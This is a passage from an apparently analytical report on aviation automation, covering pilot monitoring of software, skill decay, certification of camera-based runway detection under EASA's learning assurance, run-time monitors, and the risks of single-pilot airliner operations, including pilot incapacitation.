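|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Software twice as reliable, pilots less attentive | 500 | 50% | 250 |
| Software ten times as reliable, pilots less attentive | 100 | 50% | 50 |

Safety improves if the software's errors fall by a larger factor than the share pilots miss rises. In this example that share rises fivefold, so halving the software's errors is not enough, but cutting them to a tenth is. The better pilots were at monitoring originally, the more the software must improve to make up for the decline. If they had originally missed only 1 per cent of errors, the original system would have left ten uncaught, and even the tenfold improvement would leave more than that.

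The formula is misleading if it applies a pilot's average performance to the software's errors, because fog and glare can make both fail at once. Suppose the runway is hard to see on 5 per cent of approaches, and pilots would fail to notice a wrong runway 90 per cent of the time on those and 10 per cent of the time on the rest. On average, they would fail to notice it 14 per cent of the time (0.05 × 90 + 0.95 × 10). If the software makes 100 errors per million approaches, that average implies that pilots would miss 14 of them.

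But if 90 of the 100 errors occur on the hard approaches, the result is

(90 × 0.9) + (10 × 0.1) = 82 errors left

The true figure is almost six times the estimate. Tests that ask pilots to spot errors in ordinary conditions would not reveal this gap. Regulators would need to test pilots on the cases the software gets wrong.

Even the inattentive pilots in the first example remove half of the errors, so poor monitoring alone doesn't justify dispensing with them. But when the errors cluster in fog, pilots remove only 18 of 100, and improving the software may save more lives than urging pilots to pay attention.

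Pilots can also overrule software that is right. Beyond handover and error detection, Gaube and colleagues describe a third, more demanding aim of oversight called synergy, in which the person corrects the AI's mistakes and leaves its good outputs alone, so that the two together do better than either would separately. If pilots wrongly broke off one correct approach in 10,000, there would be about 100 needless go-arounds per million approaches, a modest drawback compared with the benefit of catching 50 wrong landings.

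Organisations may also stop maintaining skills they rarely need. Gan and Gan model an organisation that uses an automated checker alongside human reviewers and decides how much reviewer practice to pay for. While the checker works, the organisation detects 99.3 per cent of errors with the most informative checker and 86.8 per cent with the least informative. But the most informative checker makes practice seem less worthwhile, so the organisation pays for none. When that checker first fails, the reviewers detect 21.5 per cent of errors, compared with 75.0 per cent in the organisation with the least informative checker.

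If those figures stayed fixed, the better checker would catch more errors overall unless it was unavailable more than about 19 per cent of the time. Aircraft equipment that failed so often would not enter service. But failures may coincide with the hardest approaches, when the pilot's skill matters most.

The figures come from a numerical illustration, and the organisation in the model can drop routine practice altogether, whereas regulators set minimum training for airline pilots. However, the people in the model foresee the loss of skill and accept it to save money, and an airline under pressure to cut training costs could reason the same way.

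### Practice

Regulators have mostly responded to the loss of skill by asking for more practice. In 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to include manual flying in training and passenger flights, after it saw an increase in handling errors. Later that year, the PARC/CAST working group recommended giving pilots opportunities to fly by hand, having found pilots who relied too much on automation and were reluctant to take over.

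Three years later, the Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the FAA had no process for ensuring that pilots who trained to monitor automation also stayed proficient at manual flying. According to Gan and Gan, the FAA was also poorly placed to find out how often pilots flew manually, so it could not measure whether airlines were using the remedy it had recommended.

Binding rules set low minimums for recent practice, and meeting them does not show whether a person would notice a plausible mistake. An American airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type in the previous 90 days. The requirements for nuclear reactor operators are stricter. To keep an active licence, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter, and one who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning.

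Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that some pilots avoid flying by hand on passenger flights because they fear setting off alerts in the airline's flight-data monitoring. Most of those surveyed valued practice on real flights, and the article concludes that simulators alone are not enough. It also reports that at one large airline, 30 per cent of pilots made excessive, repeated rudder movements after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. The rudder measurement covers only that airline, and the survey records opinions, but airlines could cheaply remove this deterrent to hand-flying by not penalising small deviations during declared practice.

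There is fairly good evidence, mainly from *Flying the Needles*, that practice preserves hand-flying skills, but weaker evidence that it preserves the ability to recognise unusual failures. In Casner's experiment, pilots whose airlines had them practise with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others, perhaps because they had rehearsed only a few familiar faults. Bainbridge had warned that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, and recommended teaching general strategies for working with incomplete information.

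Training for camera software could follow that advice by adding unexpected errors, such as a convincing outline in the wrong place, to otherwise uneventful simulator approaches. Planting such errors on real flights would be unwise because it would be dangerous and because, as Bainbridge points out, people stop trusting a system that seems to fail often.

Gan and Gan show why retraining after a problem appears can be too late. If skill declines by 10 per cent each month and retraining takes effect only in the fourth month, people have to start with about 1.37 times the skill they need (1 ÷ 0.9³). A pilot who discovers at 200 feet that the aircraft is approaching the wrong runway has no time to retrain and must already have the necessary skill.

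Airlines can also get more from pilots' existing skill by accepting more false alarms. In the same model, detection just after the checker fails rises from 21.5 to 50.6 per cent when the false-alarm rate rises from 5 to 20 per cent. On an approach, this would mean telling pilots to go around whenever they had even a slight doubt. This policy suits landings because a needless go-around usually uses only extra time and fuel, but an aircraft short of fuel could not make many.

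### Explanations

Explanations are meant to let pilots check the reasoning behind an output. Bainbridge pointed out that if operators have to follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must use methods they understand and work at a speed they can keep up with, even if another method would be more efficient.

Diversion software can meet that condition reasonably well. It could list the fuel remaining on arrival, the crosswind and the runway length for each airport, and a pilot could challenge any of these figures. Image recognition is much harder to explain. EASA lists the limits of human comprehension among the main challenges of machine learning, because the models are complex and chance plays a part in producing them.

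The software could highlight the part of an image that led it to identify a runway, but in fog a pilot still couldn't tell whether the highlighted shape was a runway. A confidence score would help when it was low, but a high score for a wrong identification would do harm by giving the pilot even less reason to look again.

Gaube and colleagues suggest that effective oversight may require explanations and information about uncertainty, but these don't guarantee it. An explanation is useful to a pilot mainly when it points to something the pilot can check independently. For example, "Runway 27, because the compass reads 270 degrees" is easier to check than a confidence percentage, even an accurate one.

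For slower decisions, software could withhold its recommendation until the pilot had made a provisional choice. That would keep pilots practiced at making decisions and show where the pilot and the software really disagree. It would also lose most of the time the software saves, so it makes more sense for a diversion in cruise than for smoke on board.

### Adaptive task sharing

A computer could take over tasks when the pilot is busy and hand them back later. Ballas (1992) describes a version in which the computer takes over one task when another becomes harder. The pilot then performs the automated task only some of the time, which makes it hard to design displays that help the pilot resume it. EASA's supervised level allows tasks to shift between pilot and computer in this way.

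Experiments that Bainbridge reviews give the idea limited support. In one, people controlled a single simple process better by hand, but an autopilot improved performance in a more complex cockpit simulator. In another, pilots using an autopilot reported planning less deeply in abnormal outside conditions, but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency. An autopilot therefore helps most when the workload is high and using it frees the pilot to think about a different problem.

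Bainbridge quotes an earlier finding that people willingly left most of the work to a computer when they had little to do, but overrode it much more often when they were busy. Adaptive sharing requires nearly the opposite. A pilot under pressure might take back a task the software had just taken over.

*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) mentions a different approach, in which designers automate no task completely so that the person keeps a general picture of the whole operation. This should reduce the shift from active to passive work that Endsley and Kiris blamed for lost awareness. But Casner's pilots missed more speeds with the autothrottle on than when they moved the levers themselves, which suggests that sharing a task can be harder than doing all of it.

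Any changing division of work also has to be clear to both pilots. Bainbridge cites research showing that people need to know which tasks the computer is handling and how. Otherwise, they face the same confusion as a team that hasn't agreed who does what. Software that takes over the radio because the pilot is overloaded must therefore make that clear just when the pilot has the least attention to spare.

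## Can such automation be shown safe without a pilot as backup?

Regulators already approve automation that pilots can do little to correct, such as automatic landing in thick fog. Engineers can make the safety case for it because they can work out how the radio beams and the height signal might fail. Nobody has yet made an equivalent case for an airliner that finds the runway with a camera. The usual methods depend on someone writing down what the software should do, and nobody can do that for perception.

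### How regulators approve conventional software

Certification of a large airliner starts from the harm a failure could do. Engineers list the ways each function could fail and classify each failure by its effect. European and American guidance then limits how often failures of each class may occur:

| Severity | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | Usual software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
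| Major | Much more work, or a significant loss of safety margin | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, or serious injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A |

The guidance describes a failure within the last limit as "extremely improbable". The number comes from a rough calculation. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of those. Regulators assumed that an airliner might have 100 possible catastrophic failures. For a new type to do no worse than the existing record, each of them could happen at most

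(1 ÷ 1,000,000) × (1 ÷ 10) ÷ 100 = 1 in a billion per hour

The rules add that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

These limits work well for hardware, which breaks at rates engineers can measure. If a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours, two independent sensors will both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But a software mistake is present in every copy, so a second copy doesn't protect against it. Engineers therefore follow an industry standard, DO-178C, instead of giving software a failure rate. The standard requires more evidence at each higher assurance level.

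Much of that evidence consists of tracing, in which developers link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They also link the code back to the requirements to confirm that every part of it has a purpose. For example, Airbus's runway-overrun system has to warn the crew below 500 feet if the aircraft cannot stop on a dry runway. An engineer can find the code for this warning and test it with stopping distances just inside and just outside the limit.

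Tracing shows that the code does what the requirements specify, but not that the requirements were sensible. MCAS, the software involved in the 737 MAX crashes, followed a dangerous one-line rule.

### Why "recognise a runway" does not fit

Nobody would know when a list of rules for recognizing a runway was complete. A rule such as "find a long grey strip with white stripes at one end" would need further rules for exceptions, because snow can hide the stripes, a wet runway can reflect the sky, and a taxiway is also a long grey strip.

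Engineers can write a requirement for the result, such as placing each corner of the runway within two pixels of its true position. But in a neural network, training encodes the steps from the pixels to the corner in millions of numbers, and an inspector cannot trace any one of them to a requirement.

The industry recognised the problem early. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* reviews why engineers cannot reliably use the existing standards for machine learning. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) calls the requirement-driven framework "unsuitable for certifying AI-based systems". EASA's answer, in an early paper quoted by Aviation Today (2021), was to shift the burden of proof towards the data and the training. The agency said the main challenge was to guarantee that software trained on a sample would work on new data.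 It called the new kind of evidence "learning assurance".

### The visual landing case

EASA tried the idea on a landing aid from Daedalean, a Swiss company, and works through the case in its 2024 concept paper. The system guides small private aircraft to hard-surface runways, by day and in good weather. A camera on the nose supplies colour images of 512 by 512 pixels. Conventional software prepares each image, a neural network locates the runway and its corners, and conventional software then calculates the aircraft's position and smooths the result from one image to the next. The pilot sees how far the aircraft is above, below or to the side of the glide path, much as with an instrument landing system.

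The system only informs the pilot, so EASA puts it at Level 1A. Even so, EASA says it could contribute to failures up to Hazardous severity, and to worse ones if somebody connected it to an autopilot. On an airliner, software that could contribute to a Hazardous failure must normally meet level B, and EASA does not yet accept machine learning at that level, though the limits are less strict for small aircraft.

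Learning assurance takes the developer through roughly these steps:

1. Declare the operational design domain. Here it covers altitude, glide slope, distance from the runway, sideways deviation, time of day and weather, along with the brightness and contrast of the image.
2. Collect images from across that domain and label them. People marked the four corners of the runway in every image, and others checked a sample of their work.
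3. Split the images into sets for training, for tuning and for a final test. Separate groups prepared the training and test sets, and nobody labelled the test images until the test phase. The developers also made sure that the test did not consist only of runways the network had trained on, since a network could do well on those by memorising them.
4. Train the network, then repeat the training on different subsets of the data. If the results change a lot, the network depends too heavily on a few images.
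5. Measure its errors on the test set and estimate how well it will do on new images.
6. Move the network to the computer that will fly and test it again, because converting it can change its behaviour.
7. Go back and check that the declared domain and the data were right in the first place.

Two of the error measures concern whether the software finds the runway at all:

precision = correct detections ÷ all detections

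recall = correct detections ÷ all runways present

If 100 images each contain one runway, and the software reports 98 runways and gets 95 right, its precision is 97 per cent and its recall 95 per cent. A third measure, the Jaccard distance, compares the box that the software draws with the correct one:

Jaccard distance = 1 − (area the boxes share ÷ area they cover together)

A single bad image matters little if the next one is good, so the case also sets requirements for errors over a sequence of images. The developers then calculated how much an image error would shift the aircraft's estimated position.

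Other navigation systems and the pilot's own view limit the harm. The developers compared the system's output with satellite navigation and, where available, an instrument landing system. EASA suggests recording disagreements in service for the same purpose. The pilot can also see the real runway, and the display shows an enlarged picture with the detected corners, so a misplaced corner should be visible. The system switches off its guidance if it receives an unfamiliar image or is very uncertain.

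EASA judged that these measures could be sufficient without additional protection. That is reasonable for an advisory display on a clear day, but much of the reassurance comes from the pilot being able to see outside. The case is also an illustration rather than a certification. The developers did not write a complete set of requirements, and the flight tests used ordinary, uncertified computer hardware.

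### Coverage, generalisation and robustness

The steps specify what a developer must show but not always how. EASA therefore commissioned a research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find practical methods and tools for three of the hardest parts. According to EASA, the project examined whether data are complete and representative, whether a model generalises to new cases, and whether it is robust. However, *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), published two years after the concept paper, reports that there are still no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods developers should use.

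Complete coverage is hard even in theory. The landing case has eight listed parameters. If a developer divided each into five bands, there would be 5⁸, or 390,625, combinations. Some could not occur, but even a very large collection of images would have no examples of many others. The collection might also miss a parameter that nobody listed, such as roadworks beside the runway.

*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) gives a good picture of the publicly known state of the art. The team, which includes researchers from Airbus and Thales, used three sources of satellite imagery and two flight simulators to produce about 110,000 artificial images of runways at 260 busy airports. The images cover the approach from 6,000 metres to 280 metres before the start of the runway. They show only good weather, partly because some of the image sources cannot simulate anything else.

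The task is difficult at the far end of that range. The images are 1,024 pixels wide and cover 60 degrees, so a runway 45 metres wide takes up only about seven pixels at 6,000 metres. If software judged distance from the width alone, overestimating the width by one pixel would put the runway almost 800 metres too close. Real systems also use the runway's length and shape, which reduces the problem.

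Bougacha and colleagues reserved about half the airports to test generalisation. One detector's average precision, a measure that combines precision and recall, was 0.97 out of 1 when a box had to overlap the true one by at least half to count as correct. It fell to 0.81 when the required overlap was three-quarters. These are good results for research software, but they fall far short of evidence that a system would fail only once in a billion hours. They also cover only the first stage of landing by camera, because other software must then find the corners and calculate the aircraft's position.

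A detector trained only on images from the X-Plane simulator did well on other X-Plane images but poorly on all the other sources. It had apparently learned how X-Plane draws runways. Training on all five sources gave the best average result. But all five are artificial, and images from a real camera with a dirty lens could differ more from simulated images than the simulators' images differ from one another.

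A separate problem is that a network can keep detecting runways after the aircraft leaves the conditions its developers declared. Bougacha and colleagues trained one detector only on runways that the aircraft was approaching within the permitted angles, yet it still detected 4,632 of 8,178 runways just outside those limits. Other equipment therefore has to enforce the limits. A conventional sensor can do this for distance or bank angle, but it is much harder for "good weather".

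Robustness means small changes in the input don't cause large changes in the output. Bougacha and colleagues cite work that used formal verification, or mathematical proof about software, on networks that locate points on a runway. Such a proof can show that a slightly brighter image won't move the estimated position of a corner by more than a set amount, but not that the corner belonged to a runway. In the landing case, the developers also mapped which parts of an image influenced the network most, to catch a network that relied on a nearby building instead of the runway.

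### The industry standard

Developers could gather this evidence more easily if they had an agreed standard to follow, as they do for conventional software. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write standards for the aviation industry, formed a joint committee in 2019 to produce one. SAE calls it ARP6983, and EUROCAE calls it ED-324.

The ED-324 standard is behind schedule. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from August to mid-September 2025. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information, worked cases and an analysis of reinforcement learning (software that learns by trial and error) are due in June 2027.

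Six months is a modest delay for a first standard in a new field. Until the standard appears, developers have to agree their methods with the regulator project by project. EASA allows for this and says applicants can use its concept paper as a basis. The standard will give developers and regulators a common list of evidence, but a developer could supply everything on it without knowing how often the software fails.

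### The arithmetic of testing

Testing seems the obvious way to find out. Suppose software has a constant chance p of failing in any hour, and the hours are independent. Then

chance of no failures in n hours = (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ᵖⁿ

If n hours pass without a failure, the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent. That happens when pn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so

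upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

Showing a failure rate below one in a billion per hour would take about three billion flight hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would need more than 340 years. If the developers changed the software during that time, they would, strictly speaking, have to start again unless they could show that the change made no difference.

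Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also considered models that predict reliability from the rate at which testers find and fix faults, and concluded that these would still require excessive testing.

Simulation doesn't solve the problem either. A company with enough computers could simulate three billion hours, but it would learn only how often the software fails in the simulator. The detector that did well only on X-Plane images shows how misleading that failure rate could be.

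Redundancy helps much less when a single cause can defeat both systems. If two systems fail independently, each may fail as often as once in about 31,600 hours, because the chance of both failing in the same hour is then one in a billion. Each would need only about 95,000 hours of testing without a failure to show this. But if one in 1,000 of the first system's failures has a cause that also defeats the second, such as a patch of glare, both would fail together about once in 31.6 million hours, more than 30 times as often as the limit allows.

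Butler and Finelli's most important point is that, to show by experiment that two programs almost never fail together, engineers would have to test them together for as long as they would test one very reliable program. Experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task gave reason to doubt that such programs fail independently. Two neural networks that learned from the same images seem even less likely to fail independently. A camera and a radio receiver share fewer weaknesses, so the case for their independence is stronger, but it rests on their design rather than on test results.

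Conventional software has never passed a three-billion-hour test, and the flaw that made Qantas flight 72 pitch down appeared only once in more than 28 million flight hours. Regulators accept conventional software largely on design evidence, because people can read its rules and check each one. The design evidence for a neural network is weaker, and testing cannot compensate for that.

Testing is still useful for smaller claims. An airline that makes 1,000 landings a day could run a camera system in shadow operations for a year. If engineers found no errors in those 365,000 landings, they could put the error rate below about one in 122,000 landings, assuming they could recognise every error and the landings were independent. That is close to the evidence needed for a failure classed as Major. A sensible design would therefore ensure that a camera software error has only moderate consequences.

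### Monitoring the software in flight

One way to show that such automation is safe without a pilot is to add a run-time monitor, a simpler system that watches the complex one and switches control to a backup when it leaves safe limits. Engineers can certify the monitor and the backup by conventional means. Errors in the complex software are then tolerable as long as the monitor detects them in time and the backup can recover. Auto GCAS, which pulls fighter jets away from the ground, could fill both roles for any software flying the aircraft, since it depends only on where the aircraft is heading.

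In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) describe a check for camera-based landing that they developed with funding from an Airbus subsidiary. The method is adapted from one that satellite navigation receivers use to detect a faulty satellite. A neural network first estimates where the runway's four corners are in the image and how uncertain each estimate is. The corners give eight coordinates, two for each corner, while the aircraft's position and orientation have only six unknowns. The check uses the extra information in the coordinates to look for contradictions among them.

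The software finds the position and orientation that best explain the four corners. It then calculates where the corners of the real runway, whose dimensions it knows, would appear from there. In simplified form,

inconsistency = sum of (difference in each coordinate ÷ its uncertainty)²

A large result means that no possible aircraft position explains the network's output, so the system rejects the image. In one example, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. Valentin and colleagues then artificially introduced the same error across their validation images, and the check clearly separated the altered results from the normal ones. The best network located corners to within half a pixel on average, and all the networks they tried processed 30 to 60 images a second on a laptop.

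The check tests whether the corners agree with one another. If all the errors are perfectly correlated, the corners can agree and still be wrong. For example, at an airport with two parallel runways of the same size, a network that outlined the wrong runway perfectly would pass. Satellite navigation, a radio beam, or a pilot who knew which runway to expect could expose that mistake.

The uncertainty estimates also come from the network being examined, and Valentin and colleagues warn that they may be badly wrong in conditions unlike the training data. They were slightly too small even on familiar data, and the team suggests increasing them by about 20 per cent for safety-critical use. The evidence on missed faults is also limited. With 1,261 validation images, even a perfect result would rule out only a miss rate above about one in 420, and only for that type of error. The images came from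 a data set, not test flights.

A newer approach is to examine the network's internal signals. Valentin and Bruvik (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, trained a network on the LARD 2.0 images and separated its internal signals into interpretable parts. They propose that a developer should at least show that the network distinguishes content from style and relies largely on content. Presumably, the shape of the runway would count as content and the look of a particular simulator as style. A monitor could then warn when an image produced internal signals outside the model's scope, which could catch some geometrically consistent errors. The evidence so far is a demonstration on one model, and Valentin and Bruvik say that how to provide such evidence for neural networks is an open technical problem.

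A monitor also needs a backup that can safely finish the flight when it rejects the software's output. A conventional autopilot can break off an approach and climb away, which gains time. But if every airport within range is in fog and has no radio beams, the aircraft will have to use the camera again.

Monitors work best when safety depends on something measurable. A monitor can check an aircraft's distance from terrain, for example, without any information about why the aircraft is descending. It can only partly check whether a diversion is wise. It could reject an airport that was out of range or had too short a runway, but two airports might pass those checks, one closer to a hospital and the other further from a thunderstorm. To choose between them, the monitor would need the same judgement as the software it was checking, and engineers would have just as much trouble certifying it.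 EASA's idea of delegating oversight to a second system has the same problem.

### Counting the pilot as a barrier

Conventional certification already relies on pilots to handle some failures. If an engine fails after take-off, for example, the safety case assumes that the crew will keep the aircraft under control and climb away. This assumption is fair because the instruments show the failure clearly and crews repeatedly practise responding to it in simulators.

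The 737 MAX shows how such an assumption can fail. In 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to unwanted MCAS commands without the other alerts that a faulty sensor would set off. The pilots in the tests faced an easier problem than the crews who died. A developer of camera software would make the same mistake if it tested pilots on obvious errors in good visibility and then assumed they would also catch errors in glare.

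Even a genuine contribution from the pilot may be worth less than it seems. Rearranging the formula for residual failures gives

allowed software failure rate = allowed accident rate ÷ share of failures the pilot misses

If the limit is one in a billion per hour and pilots miss 10 per cent of the software's failures, the software can be allowed to fail once in 100 million hours. Showing that by testing alone would still take 300 million hours without a failure. Pilots who missed only one failure in 1,000 would reduce the testing to three million hours, which is long but conceivable for a large fleet.

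The developer would then have to prove that pilots catch failures that reliably. By the same arithmetic, about 30 surprise tests without a miss would support a miss rate below 10 per cent, but supporting a rate below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000. Each test would need a crew that did not expect the failure, and a crew that has just faced one in a simulator will expect another. A regulator could therefore reasonably give pilots credit for catching nine failures in ten, but hardly ever for catching 999 in 1,000.

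A pilot should count as a safety barrier only if the pilot has evidence independent of the software and enough time to act on it, and if tests confirm that pilots catch the software's mistakes. The tests should use mistakes the software has really made and ordinary line pilots who are busy with other work. If crews do worse in service than the tests predicted, the regulator should reduce the safety credit given for having a pilot.

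EASA applies a similar principle to the AI tools that aviation companies use on the ground. A tool may not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output, but it does if people rely on the output without checking it. By that standard, the safety case could count a pilot's visual check of the runway on a clear day but should not count one in thick fog, even with two pilots on board.

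Some automation can be shown safe with little or no credit for a pilot as backup, as EHang's pilotless aircraft and conventional automatic landing show. An airliner that used a camera to land in fog could also be shown safe if an independent system, such as radio guidance, could detect the camera's mistakes and complete the landing. The safety case would then depend mostly on the radio guidance, and the camera would add little at airports that already have it. At airports without radio guidance, where a camera would be most useful, no accepted method can yet show that the camera software alone meets the limit for catastrophic failures. EASA's proposed credit for a net safety benefit would not solve this problem, because it excludes the most catastrophic kinds of failure.

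## What happens when one pilot is removed

An airliner with one pilot at the controls would still have a person to find the runway and decide where to land, so it could do without much of the perception software that nobody yet knows how to certify. Automation would have to replace the second pilot's help, including sharing the work, catching mistakes and taking over if the first pilot collapses.

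Manufacturers have proposed two ways to fly airliners with one pilot at the controls. In extended minimum crew operations (eMCO), two pilots are aboard, but during parts of the cruise one flies alone while the other sleeps. Airlines now put extra pilots on the longest flights so that one can rest while two stay at the controls, and eMCO would let them carry fewer pilots. In single-pilot operations (SiPO), a large airliner has only one pilot in the cockpit from take-off to landing.

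### The study for EASA

EASA commissioned the Dutch and German aerospace centres, NLR and DLR, to find out whether either version could be as safe as flying with two pilots. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, June 2025) concluded that equal safety for eMCO "can currently not be demonstrated".

The researchers described what two pilots do in about 25 scenarios, from a routine radio call to an engine failure, and then worked out what would change if one of them were asleep. They drew on earlier studies, industry interviews, a large survey of European pilots and two simulator experiments. One, in an A320 simulator, examined fatigue, boredom and the effects of waking up, and the other, in an A350 simulator, examined normal flying and failures. The rest period lasted 150 minutes, including the time to wake up and be briefed.

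They assumed that the autopilot would stay on throughout, that the aircraft would avoid collisions and make emergency descents automatically, and that the crew would prepare diversion plans before departure. If anything serious happened, the pilot flying would call the resting pilot back.

The conclusion leaves open the possibility of equal safety, because the researchers used today's two-pilot cockpit as their reference and the manufacturers gave them no details of the systems under development for eMCO. A system that nobody outside Airbus has seen might solve some of the problems. But a regulator cannot credit a system it has not examined, and it is reasonable to expect the companies that want the change to supply the evidence.

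The study has had less outside scrutiny than its importance deserves. Ferraiuolo (2025) records in *Final Report on Stakeholder Engagement* that the project consulted the manufacturers Airbus, Dassault and Embraer as well as pilots' associations. However, because the subject was so sensitive, the project set no target for scientific articles and avoided public conferences. Only 28 people took part in the final event, which was originally meant to be public.

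### The second pilot's jobs

The table lists the main jobs and what automation would need to do instead. Many jobs mix different kinds of work, so the last column is approximate.

| Second pilot's job | What automation would need to do | Kind of task |
|---|---|---|
| Check height, speed and heading | Compare them with their targets and warn of a difference | Measurement |
| Help avoid other aircraft | Fly collision-avoidance instructions automatically | Measurement |
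| Talk to controllers | Understand speech, reply and notice a missed call; text messages would make this easier | Perception |
| Work through failure checklists | Identify the fault, show the steps and confirm each action | Measurement, but judgement if the symptoms fit no checklist |
| Catch slips | Compare each entry or switch with what the situation calls for | Measurement for predictable actions, otherwise judgement |
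| Challenge decisions | Form an independent view, for example of where to divert | Judgement |
| Notice that the other pilot is unwell | Recognise drowsiness, confusion or odd behaviour | Perception and judgement |
| Deal with trouble in the cabin | Make sense of what the cabin crew report and decide whether to land | Judgement |
| Take over | Keep the aircraft stable, choose an airport and land | Measurement at an equipped runway; judgement in choosing it |

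Automation already does much of the measurement. A second person is useful for most of the remaining jobs because they may see the situation differently.

### Workload and mistakes

The pilots in the A320 simulator rated their workload during a quiet cruise as comfortable or lower. Failures are harder to handle. A pilot who smells smoke may have to put on a mask and goggles, then shut down parts of the electrical or air-conditioning system one at a time to find the source. With two pilots, one can do this while the other flies and talks to controllers.

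In the A350 simulator, a complex failure sometimes produced a high workload, although this varied a good deal between crews. Rutten and colleagues concluded that eMCO would require an autopilot that still worked after a system failure. This requirement is hard to meet because some failures disconnect the autopilot, and in EASA's Proxima example the airliner loses it altogether.

Pilots could reduce their workload by asking for help early. When a passenger fell ill in the experiment, pilots who expected the situation to get worse and promptly ended a colleague's rest had a lower workload than those who waited. An airline would have to encourage this even if many rest periods ended unnecessarily, because a pilot who worries about waking a tired colleague is likely to wait too long.

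One pilot handling the medical emergency alone made a mistake in choosing a diversion airport. The crew corrected it only after the other pilot returned and they went through the FOR-DEC routine together. We can't tell from a single case how often this would happen, but it shows that a second pilot can help catch a mistake.

An invented example shows how much protection could disappear. Suppose a pilot misses 20 per cent of his own mistakes, and a colleague misses 30 per cent of those that are left. Then

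mistakes left with one pilot = 20%

mistakes left with two pilots = 20% × 30% = 6%

Removing the second pilot would more than triple the number of uncorrected mistakes. The remaining pilot could check everything again, but someone who misreads a chart once may well misread it again. Software could do part of the checking, for instance by comparing the altitude a pilot selects with the one a controller sent by text. Rutten and colleagues expect this to work for some predictable tasks but not for every decision.

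### Incapacitation

Total incapacitation in flight is rare, but estimates of the rate differ. *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites 0.45 cases per 10 million flight hours, or about one in every 22 million hours. The eMCO report puts the probability of sudden, complete incapacitation in pilots aged 55 to 65 at about one in a million, apparently per flight hour. Age may explain some of the difference.

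Even the lower rate is 45 times the limit of one in a billion per hour for catastrophic failures. A single-pilot airliner that crashed whenever its pilot collapsed would therefore be unacceptable. If pilots collapsed once in a million hours, the automation could fail to save the aircraft about once in 1,000 times:

(1 ÷ 1,000,000) × (1 ÷ 1,000) = 1 in a billion per hour

That target is far more achievable than one failure in a billion hours for the automation itself, and about 3,000 realistic tests without a failure would support it. But it covers the whole sequence of detecting the pilot's collapse, keeping control, choosing an airport and landing. Automatic landing at an equipped runway is the best-developed of these steps, and detecting the collapse is one of the least.

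Even a second pilot does not notice subtle incapacitation instantly. In a 1971 experiment that Rutten and colleagues cite, pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes to detect a simulated case, with an average of 90 seconds. On a 3-degree approach at 70 metres per second, an airliner would descend about 1,100 feet in 90 seconds. Standard calls near the ground should shorten the delay, since the pilot monitoring takes over after two challenges without a response. Software could apply that rule fairly easily, but imitating a colleague who notices that the other pilot looks pale and asks what is wrong would be harder.

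The researchers found no single instrument that detects every form of incapacitation. Each of the alternatives has an obvious gap:

- Cameras can measure blinking and eyelid closure, but sunglasses or changing light may make them unreliable.
- Software can look for illogical inputs, but a healthy pilot in cruise may make no inputs for a long time.
- A device that the pilot has to respond to at intervals, like those on trains, could detect sleep, but a confused pilot might still respond.
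- Cabin crew could visit every 15 minutes. They would then find a sudden collapse after 7.5 minutes on average, and many cargo flights have no cabin crew.

Older accident figures show what happens when nobody can take over. From 1980 to 1989, American records contained 32 cases of incapacitation on charter and similar flights, which led to 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot. In the 51 cases on scheduled airline flights over the same period, the other pilot landed safely each time. This comparison overstates the risk for a future single-pilot aircraft, because those charter aircraft had nothing like Garmin's Autoland. The accident data may also have missed lone pilots who recovered in time.

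Partial incapacitation is probably much more common than total collapse. Of the survey's 6,300 respondents, 4,161 gave information about incapacitation or impairment. Their answers imply that a pilot notices subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice in every 1,000 flight hours, or once in 50 ten-hour flights. The survey did not define subtle incapacitation, and the answers seem to include ordinary fatigue. Pilots with an incident to report may also have been more likely to reply. But even if the true rate were a hundred times lower, it would be well above the rate of total collapse.

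Partial incapacitation also creates a problem of authority. A second pilot who sees that the captain is confused can say so and, if necessary, take control. Software that replaced the second pilot could warn about the confusion, but to protect the flight from it, the software would have to be able to overrule a conscious pilot who insisted on being fit. ECA and IFALPA want pilots to be able to override any such software, which is very hard to reconcile with a one-pilot cockpit.

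### Fatigue and waking up

One pilot would rest more under eMCO, but the other might become dangerously tired. In the A320 experiment, 80 per cent of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot was at the controls. Several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep, and pilots flying alone reported being bored throughout.

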